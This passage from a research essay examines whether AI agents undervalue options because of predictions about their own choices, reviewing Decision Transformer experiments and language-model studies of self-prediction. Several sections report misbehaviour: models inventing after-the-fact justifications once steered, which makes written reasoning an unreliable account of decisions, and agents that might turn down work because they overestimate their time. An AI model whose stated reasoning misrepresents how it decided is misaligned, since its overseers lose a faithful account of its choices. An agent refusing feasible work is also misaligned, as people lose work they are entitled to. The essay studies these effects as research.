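Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, because they have to choose diamonds in both later rounds too. Half of those who start with a heart win, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates winners also starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. But when it starts with a diamond, it chooses diamonds in both later rounds, because every recorded winner who started that way did so. Starting with a diamond would always win for this model, but it chooses as if that would win only a quarter of the time.

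The model predicts the recorded players perfectly, but it evaluates the first move by how those players continued, even though it will make the later moves itself. A bigger model or more recordings of the same players wouldn't fix this mistake.

The mistake can be worse if the recorded players differ in skill. If a strong opening is common among weak players, the model may treat its own use of that opening as evidence that it is weak. Demski's chess player makes the same inference. She believes that only poor players put their queens in danger, so she expects to bungle the checkmate if she endangers hers.

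Intervening on the first move would block this inference, but it wouldn't help in the card game. The random players' first choices don't predict their later ones, so a diamond wins a quarter of the time whether the model conditions or intervenes. The model needs an accurate forecast of its own later play. Its past behaviour is useful evidence for that forecast, though not for which box holds a prize. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that treat these two questions separately, using a self-model to predict their own actions and an environment model to predict what they will observe next.

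### Training a model on its own games

Douglas and colleagues prove that a model can correct the mistake by repeatedly training on its own games. Let π be a policy, and let R = 1 mean that the game ends in a win. They define an operation that replaces π with a policy that imitates π's own wins:

$$\mathcal{G}(\pi)(a \mid s) = p_\pi(a \mid s, R = 1).$$

The new probability of action a in situation s is the fraction of π's wins from s in which it took a. In practice, the designer has the model play many games, trains it on the ones it won, and repeats this.

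The paper defines the incoherence of a policy π as the KL divergence between 𝒢(π) and π, added up over all situations. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The theorem applies to games with a limited number of steps, situations and actions. If the original policy gives every action some probability in every situation, applying 𝒢 repeatedly leads towards an optimal policy, and the incoherence shrinks towards zero.

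The proof works backwards from the last move. Each round of training reweights the possible last moves in proportion to their chance of winning, so the model gradually comes to play only the best ones. Once it plays the last move well, the results of its games reflect the true value of the move before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move. In the card game, the model that imitates winners starts with odds of 1 to 2 in favour of a diamond. Further rounds of training change the odds to 1 to 1, then 2 to 1, then 4 to 1.

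Douglas and colleagues tested both failures on small transformers. For the delusion, they used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings were always the same, and the other five varied from game to game. The recorded experts knew the whole code, but the model saw only the switches and what the experts did. After guessing the last five settings itself, the model was far too confident that the padlock would open, because it always had for the experts.

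Training the model on its own attempts, including the failures, made its predictions more realistic, reducing the measured delusion from 1.3863 to 0.1773. But its accuracy at finding the code hardly changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained only on random play had an accuracy of 0.05%.

To study incoherence, they trained a Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and asked it to play like a winner against a random opponent. They then trained it on 10,000 of its own games and repeated the process. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5.

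| Training | Score when first | Score when second | Incoherence when first | Incoherence when second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All possible games | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| One round on its own games | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| Two rounds on its own games | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The model's scores improved, mostly in the first round. Its incoherence fell and then rose again, and when the model went first, incoherence ended up slightly higher than before. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is only about what happens after many repetitions. But it means the experiment doesn't show that the model played better because it became less incoherent.

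### A safe 5 or a risky 10

Incoherence can also make a model choose a smaller payoff. Suppose a model can choose a safe option that yields 5, or a risky one that yields 10 if the model does the next step well and 0 otherwise. The recorded players did that step well 40% of the time, so the model assigns a 40% chance to doing it well itself. It therefore values the risky option at 0.4 × 10 = 4 and chooses the safe one.

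If the model really would do the next step well only 40% of the time, the risky option is worth 4 and the model should take the 5. But if it can tell which action at the next step leads to the 10, it would do that step well every time, because it always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, and the risky option is worth 10.

Training the model on its own actions doesn't correct this mistake. The model always takes the 5, so its games contain no examples of the next step on the risky path, and repeating the training provides no evidence against its estimate of 4. The theorem doesn't apply because the model assigns the risky option zero probability.

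Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, study a very similar choice. A runner can take a forest path, which succeeds three-quarters of the time, or a ridge, which always succeeds unless the runner later turns the wrong way and falls into a chasm. They redefine incoherence to separate it from poor performance, since a policy that never takes the risky first step can be consistent with its own forecasts without being the best policy.

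A model that sometimes takes the risky option can learn that option's real value from its own games. Suppose the safe option wins half the time, the risky one wins if the player does the next step well, and the recorded players chose each equally often. A model that imitates the winners takes the risky option 44% of the time. It then always does the next step well, because every winner who took the risky option did, so it wins all of those games. After one round of training on its own games, it takes the risky option 62% of the time, and after two rounds, 76%.

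A very small probability satisfies the theorem but may not be enough in practice. If the model takes the risky option once in 10,000 games on average and the designer trains it on 1,000 games, there is about a 90% chance that the option appears in none of them.

Decision Transformers get stuck when their original recordings are poor. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2024) demonstrates this with a model that chooses a number between −1 and 1. The reward is highest at 0, but the recordings include only numbers near −1 and 1. The model didn't find the peak by training on its own choices. Yan and colleagues solved this by adding a reinforcement learning method that estimates how the reward changes as the number changes, so the model could move gradually towards 0.

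*Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) reports that methods for training these models on new experience still rely mainly on imitation, and proposes using reinforcement learning alone. But improving an action gradually only works when small changes lead towards the better action. No action lies between taking the safe 5 and taking the risky 10, so the model still has to try the risky option.

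This model comes closer to the five-and-ten problem than a greedy learner does, because its low estimate depends on a forecast of its own behaviour. It therefore meets the self-reference test, although the forecast is about its next action rather than the one it is choosing now. It undervalues the risky option and takes the 5, so it doesn't get the evidence that would correct the estimate. But the forecast isn't vacuously true, and trying the risky option would produce evidence against it. The failure also isn't inevitable, because the model would have valued the risky option at 6 and taken it if the recorded players had done the next step well 60% of the time.

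### After reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a language model first on text and then on its own outputs, often through reinforcement learning. Douglas and colleagues suggest that the second stage makes models more capable partly by reducing delusions and incoherence.

There is some reason to think incoherence could survive reinforcement learning. Karwowski and Douglas cite experiments by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with neural networks tended to succeed when the action that is best if random play follows is also best if perfect play follows, and to fail when these two actions differ. A model that expects its later actions to be poor also chooses badly in problems where they differ. In 140 small, randomly generated problems, Karwowski and Douglas found a correlation of 0.40 between incoherence and how often the two actions differed. This correlation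 is modest, and they did not test neural networks.

Experiments on language models give clearer evidence about how a model's past actions affect its later ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong answers into the models' histories. The more wrong answers a history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. We would expect this if the models treated the history as evidence that whoever was doing the sums was careless. Making the models larger didn't remove the effect.

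Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have made the models aim for correct answers rather than likely continuations. But the models' written reasoning didn't mention their earlier answers, so the models may have ignored them. Removing the history also helped models without this training.

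*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar difference when researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning. R1, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, recovered much better than the other models. Among the others, success rates fell by an average of 42% for larger models and 78% for smaller ones.

These tests don't show what happens when a model's mistakes have real effects. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for this effect comes from inserted histories, with no environment for the mistakes to change. If an agent deletes the wrong file, the mistake is in its history and the file is gone, and either could cause later failures. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) studies how leaving failed actions in an agent's history affects its later decisions,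 but doesn't identify the mechanism inside the model.

Doing worse after a mistake is also different from turning down an option because you expect to do badly. Language models more often seem to overestimate their abilities. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine coding contracts. Each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the models had a 50% chance of being able to complete each one. All the models overestimated their chances, even after seeing themselves fail. Their decisions were roughly rational given these estimates.

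Overconfidence would lead to the opposite mistake in the choice between 5 and 10. A model with a 40% chance of doing the next step well might estimate it at 70%. It would then value the risky option at 7, take it, and receive 4 on average. Barkan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in this test, so the result may not carry over to models that reason before deciding. But in a separate test on longer coding tasks, models that reasoned didn't predict their own success any better than the others.

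Models often underestimate how fast they work. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) found that GPT-5's time estimates were typically about six times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's were nearly four times. They often gave estimates that would suit a person for tasks they finished in seconds. Two small open models showed no such bias.

Newer agents still tend to overestimate how long they will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents for forecasts on 222 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too high for 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's for 66% and Fable 5.1's for 63%. On average, Sol's forecasts were about three times the actual time, and the other two agents' were about 1.3 to 1.4 times.

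The agents may be judging themselves partly by the people in their training data, but they don't simply assume that they work at human speed. In a preliminary test, Sol and Fable 5 expected a skilled professional to take three to four times as long as they would themselves. An agent that needs 6 minutes but expects to need 18 might still turn down a job with a 10-minute deadline, and so never discover that it could have finished in time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured the agents' forecasts but didn't test whether those forecasts led the agents to turn down work.

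## Reasoning language models that reason about their own choices

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. That reasoning can include a prediction such as "I will probably take the $5", and everything the model writes afterwards can depend on it. So a reasoning model could have the five-and-ten problem in nearly its original form, without formal proofs.

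### What the failure would look like

Suppose a model has to choose between two jobs. After costs, the first pays $5 and the second pays $10, but working this out takes some effort. Partway through its reasoning, the model writes that it will probably pick the first job. It adds that it always picks the better-paid job, so the second must have a hidden cost that brings its pay below $5. It then picks the first job.

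A reasoning language model would commit a five-and-ten failure if it predicted its own choice, lowered its estimate of the other option because of that prediction, and rejected that option because of the lower estimate. If any of these links were missing, the model would have made a different mistake or none.

A model that misreads the second job's pay as $1 also picks the wrong job, but it would make the same mistake even if it had no idea what it was going to choose. A different model might settle on the first job before writing anything, then invent a hidden cost to justify itself. Its written reasoning might look the same, but the choice produced the invented cost, so deleting that cost would not change the choice. A model can also be correct that it would earn less than $10 from the second job, for example because the job involves translating Hungarian and the model is bad at Hungarian.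 It may then be right to turn the job down.

A person's habits are sometimes fair evidence about her options. If she always orders the soup at a certain restaurant and has forgotten why, she may reasonably suspect that the other dishes are worse, because her habit probably reflects an earlier judgement. The model in the example had never compared the jobs before, so its prediction was not evidence about the second one.

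No published study seems to have tested language models for this failure. The closest evidence is about its separate components, starting with whether models can predict what they will do.

### How well models predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the answer would be an even number or what its second character would be. Models not trained to do this did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of this kind, GPT-4o's accuracy on new tasks rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

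The trained models also predicted their own behavior better than other models could. Llama 70B was right about itself 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right about Llama 31.8% of the time. But the models had no such advantage in predicting whether they would change their answer when a user questioned it, and they failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. Binder and colleagues didn't let the models reason in writing before predicting.

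For the five-and-ten problem, it matters more whether a model can predict its own decisions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test in which two decision rules fitted a situation equally well and models had to say which they would use. All the models did only slightly better than chance.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a much broader test in *Strangers to Themselves*, on 12 models including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They measured how often each model did things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, and how this varied with the situation. Then they asked the model to predict these rates. The correlation between predictions and behaviour was only 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the model saw the exact test questions. But when they showed a model the same questions and asked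 about "capable AI agents in general", its answers predicted its own behaviour about as well (0.28). The models seem to have a general idea of how AI systems behave and little specific knowledge of themselves.

Poor self-knowledge doesn't rule out a five-and-ten failure. A model that wrongly predicts it will take the $5 might take the $5 because of that prediction, making it true. But Blandfort and Pawar also found that models described themselves more favourably than they described AI agents in general. A model with this bias might predict that it will take the $10, which would do no harm.

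Written reasoning seems to help models think about their own position. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models and 10 people on a game in which players watch objects go in and out of containers. If a player leaves the room while others are still inside, the contents may change without the player knowing, so the player should give up half a point to ask a teammate. Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance, even though some recent models could track what a teammate knew. Several recent models did as well as the people when they could reason in writing.

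When Ackerman tested whether models knew what they didn't know, reasoning models tended to do worse when they referred to themselves as "you" and better when they used "I", although very heavy use of "I" was associated with repeatedly insisting that they knew things. The worse results with "you" suggest that a model can follow a story about an agent without fully treating the agent as itself. Such a model might be less likely to make a five-and-ten error, since the error depends on connecting the agent in the problem with its own choice. But Ackerman didn't test whether models could predict their own decisions.

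*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are very poor at estimating what they would have decided in different circumstances. It proposes letting a model send the altered question to a fresh copy of itself and read the reply. This could reduce bias, but it would also give the model more reliable knowledge of its own behaviour, making it more like the agent in the five-and-ten problem.

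### What would have changed the answer

An agent comparing two bills has to consider an action it won't take. A related skill is knowing what would have led to a different decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that language models are bad at this. They tested seven models on predicting income, house prices and heart disease. In the income task, a model predicted from someone's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers then asked it to change the person's details so that it would have predicted the opposite, and checked its answer by giving it the new details in a separate conversation.

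When the models could make any change, 97% of their income examples reversed the prediction, but they often changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always succeeded, yet its changes in the heart disease task overshot by an average of half the full range of the data. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income task fell to 36%, mostly because the changes were too small.

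Unlike spurious proofs, these mistakes can be detected in a new conversation with the model. An obvious way for a model to do the task is to suggest a change, predict its own response, and adjust the change if needed. Mayne and colleagues read 30 randomly selected chains of reasoning by a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and found no explicit attempt to do this. The model often wrote as though some other system would make the prediction. Telling it to predict its own responses raised its success rate on the house price task only from 21% to 23%.

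So at least one reasoning model didn't predict its own decisions even when doing so would have helped. This is some evidence that the first step of a five-and-ten failure is rare, though we can't infer much about current models from 30 examples involving one older model.

### Attachment to an earlier answer

A model that can see a choice it has already made doesn't have to predict it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how seeing an earlier choice affects a model's confidence. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave it a chance to change its answer. They sometimes showed the model its first answer and sometimes replaced that answer with "xx". In most cases, the model also received advice from a fictional second model with a stated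 accuracy.

Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 and, since there were only two options, lowered its confidence in the other by the same amount. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep their first answer when it was visible.

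This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the five-and-ten problem. Gemma lowered its estimate of an option after seeing that it hadn't chosen that option, although its first answer gave it no new information about the city. Its confidence also rose when the fictional adviser agreed with a hidden first answer, but by about as much as the adviser's stated accuracy justified.

The model evidently still processes the question rather than just copying its earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and showed it a wrong answer as if it were its own. It abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its real answer only 8.8% of the time. This also suggests that an earlier answer has less influence when the better option is obvious, as it is with two bills on a table.

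The experiment measured confidence directly from the probabilities the model gave each answer, so it doesn't show that the model reasoned from "I chose this" to "the other must be worse". The effect could be a habit that involves no such reasoning. The model was also choosing between factual answers, so the experiment doesn't show that it would undervalue a higher-paying option.

### Whether the reasoning makes the decision

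A prediction in the written reasoning can cause a bad choice only if the model hasn't already made the choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to use a software tool, and looked for the decision in the models' internal activity before the models wrote anything. Given this early activity from one case in which a model went on to use a tool and one in which it didn't, a simple classifier could tell which was which more than 90% of the time.

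The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to push them towards the other decision. This worked in 79% of cases in one setting, but much less often in others. The written reasoning frequently defended the new decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool it had set the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the intervention, it treated the volume tool as a way of playing the song and set the volume to 100. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also reports that models invented justifications after researchers steered them towards wrong answers.

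If a model argued this way for taking the $5, the argument might look like a spurious counterfactual, but it wouldn't be the reason for the choice. So reading a chain of reasoning isn't enough to identify a five-and-ten failure.

The difficulty of the problem seems to matter. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. On questions that mainly required recall, the researchers could often identify the model's final answer near the start of its reasoning, and they could cut the reasoning by up to 80% with little loss of accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, early guesses at the model's answer were close to chance and improved as the reasoning went on, and the researchers could cut only 30%.

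*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) found that models often move from changeable guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. By contrast, *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a case in which the decision could be read from the model's internal activity only at the very end. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, a classifier using that activity did hardly better than one using the text of the problem.

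The most detailed evidence about actions comes from Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze, and interrupted its reasoning at many points to make it choose a direction. The direction it chose changed an average of six times before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. The choice therefore stayed open long enough that a remark in the reasoning could affect it.

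Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched if it had given its first choice a probability below 70%. Even when that probability was at least 95%, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6% of the time. A sentence predicting the model's choice might have a similar effect, but Okcu and colleagues didn't test one.

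Across 682 changes in the model's preferred direction, the accuracy of its answers to six questions about its surroundings changed only 2.1% of the time. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into the wall. So a model that takes the $5 after reading a prediction may still value the $10 correctly, and a test for the five-and-ten problem has to measure the model's estimates as well as its choices.

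### Newcomb-like questions

In Newcomb's problem, choosing only the big box is evidence that it is full, even though the choice doesn't change its contents. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls a problem "Newcomblike" when an action provides evidence about the world beyond what it causes. Such problems can test whether language models treat their own choices as evidence, as agents that use conditional expectations do.

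Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues wrote an early set of test questions of this kind. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), Oesterheld's group was the first to report that more capable models tend to be more favourable to evidential decision theory. Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

Kundu and colleagues tested what nine models do in a Prisoner's Dilemma when they learn how similar the other player is to them. Without this information, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With it, six models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation at a similarity score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 7 of 10 trials, and not at all at higher scores.

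The models' reasoning often treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who cooperates alone gets 0. If the other player copies the model with probability *p* and otherwise defects, the model's expected payoff is 2*p* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate whenever *p* is above one half. In this reasoning, the goal was usually to maximize the model's own payoff, not to help the other player.

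This calculation resembles the way an evidential agent compares two bills. The model works out what each action would indicate about the other player, without first predicting that it will defect. Cooperating in this test is therefore not a sign of the five-and-ten problem. An evidential reasoner could still run into the problem if it became nearly certain of its choice and associated the other action with something having gone wrong, like the agent that expects to take the $10 only if a cosmic ray hits it.

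Some models also accepted very weak information about themselves. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores that were random noise, and Gemini cooperated even when told that a score existed but was unavailable. Models like these might readily believe a prediction of their own choice.

### A direct test

An experiment could give a model the two jobs and vary only the information it gets about its own choice. The calculation should be hard enough that the model doesn't settle on an answer immediately. The wording should avoid $5 and $10 bills, because the puzzle is probably in the model's training data.

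In the basic version, the model would receive no prediction. In a second version, it would read a credible prediction that it will take the $5 job, such as a record of its choices in earlier runs. In a third, it would see what looks like its own earlier choice. The researchers could assign this choice at random, much as Kumaran's team presented a wrong answer as the model's own. Before choosing, the model would estimate what each job would pay. The correct estimates are the same in every version, because the pay depends only on the job.

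The researchers would also need versions in which the same prediction or earlier choice is attributed to another, equally capable model. If a capable model picks the $5 job after seeing all the details, its choice is a reason to think the $10 job has a drawback. A model could treat a record of its own choices as the same sort of evidence, so a lower estimate of the $10 job after a self-prediction wouldn't be enough to show a five-and-ten failure.

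The table gives made-up average estimates for the $10 job, to show how the possible results would differ.

| What the model reads | Five-and-ten failure | Treats choices as advice | Follows the prediction without revaluing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | $9 | $9 | $9 |
| Another model will take the $5 job | $9 | $7 | $9 |
| It will take the $5 job itself | $4 | $7 | $9 |

The first pattern would be evidence of a five-and-ten failure if the model also took the $5 job. The evidence would be stronger if the model's reasoning included an inference from "I will take the $5 job" to "the $10 job has a low value". Researchers could then delete that inference and let the model continue from the same point. If the model then took the $10 job, the inference probably caused the mistake.

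The second pattern would be evidence against the failure, because the model gives its own choices no special role. The third would be too, even if the model took the $5 job more often after reading the prediction. It would be following the prediction while still correctly estimating that the other job pays more, much like the models that calculated which option to explore and then chose a different one. If neither the estimates nor the choices changed, that would also be evidence against the failure, provided that the model accepted the prediction as true.

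Making the prediction credible is hard because showing it to the model may change its choice. Suppose a model takes the $5 job in 30% of runs without a prediction, but in 80% of runs after reading that it will do so. Blandfort and Pawar had a similar problem when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, since the training changed that behaviour. Researchers could use only predictions that remain accurate after the model reads them, which would also avoid lying to it.

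The model could also make the prediction itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to predict how a future version of itself will resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step. Researchers could ask for a similar prediction about the two jobs and then let the model choose. This test would be closer to the original problem but harder to interpret, because a model that misjudged the $10 job from the start would both predict the wrong choice and make it.

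A positive result might not pass the inevitability test. If the model took the $10 job after reading that it would take the $10 job, the failure would depend on what it had been told. The result would pass only if the model reasoned its way to the $5 job whatever prediction it started with. The researchers could repeat the choice, showing the model only the pay from the job it took, to see whether the low estimate persisted. They could then have it take the $10 job once and check whether it corrected the estimate.

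### Adding a proof checker

Someone could also build the original proof-search agent out of a language model. Language models can write proofs for proof checkers such as Lean, which accept a formal proof only if every step is valid. A designer who wants an agent that never acts on an invalid argument could write a short control program that prompts the model for proofs about the utility of each action, sends them to the checker, and acts only on those that pass.

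The checker wouldn't protect the agent from spurious proofs, because they are valid. The language model could also find them much faster than a program that tries every possible proof in turn, which would remove the main reason the original agents were impractical.

Whether a spurious proof exists depends on the control program. In the original derivation, PA can prove that if there is a proof favouring the $5, the agent takes the $5. If the control program considers only proofs that the language model submits, this step would require proving that the model will find such a proof. Nobody knows a practical way to prove this about a network with billions of parameters, so the original derivation doesn't work here.

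But the designer might add a backup search, in which the control program checks every possible proof up to some length if the language model finds nothing. Suppose the control program also takes the $10 by default and stops searching only if it finds a proof that the $5 pays more. The missing step now follows from the control program's code, whatever the language model writes. If the length limit is high enough, Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that a spurious proof exists within that limit.

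The backup search might take longer than the age of the universe, but it would never have to finish, because its presence in the code would be enough to make the proof possible. A capable language model could adapt the published derivation to the control program and submit the proof itself. The checker would accept it, and the agent would take the $5.

Several design choices affect the risk.

| Design choice | Riskier version | Safer version |
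|---|---|---|
| What the proofs are about | What follows if this agent outputs "ten" | What a payoff function returns for the input "ten" |
| Which proofs the agent acts on | Only proofs that something beats the default | The highest payoff proved for each action |
| What the language model is asked to prove | One particular comparison | Whatever it can about each action |
| What happens if it finds no proof | The program searches every proof up to a limit | The program stops and asks a person |

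Using a payoff function is the simplest protection because it leaves the agent's own code out of the proof, but it handles copies of the agent as badly as replacing the agent with another program does. An agent that chooses the action with the highest proved payoff doesn't have this problem and still gets the $10, but it refuses to cross the bridge in Troll Bridge.

The five-and-ten problem becomes a risk when a designer makes an agent justify its decisions with proofs about itself. A language model that proves theorems or checks other people's software doesn't face it, because its proofs aren't about its own choices.
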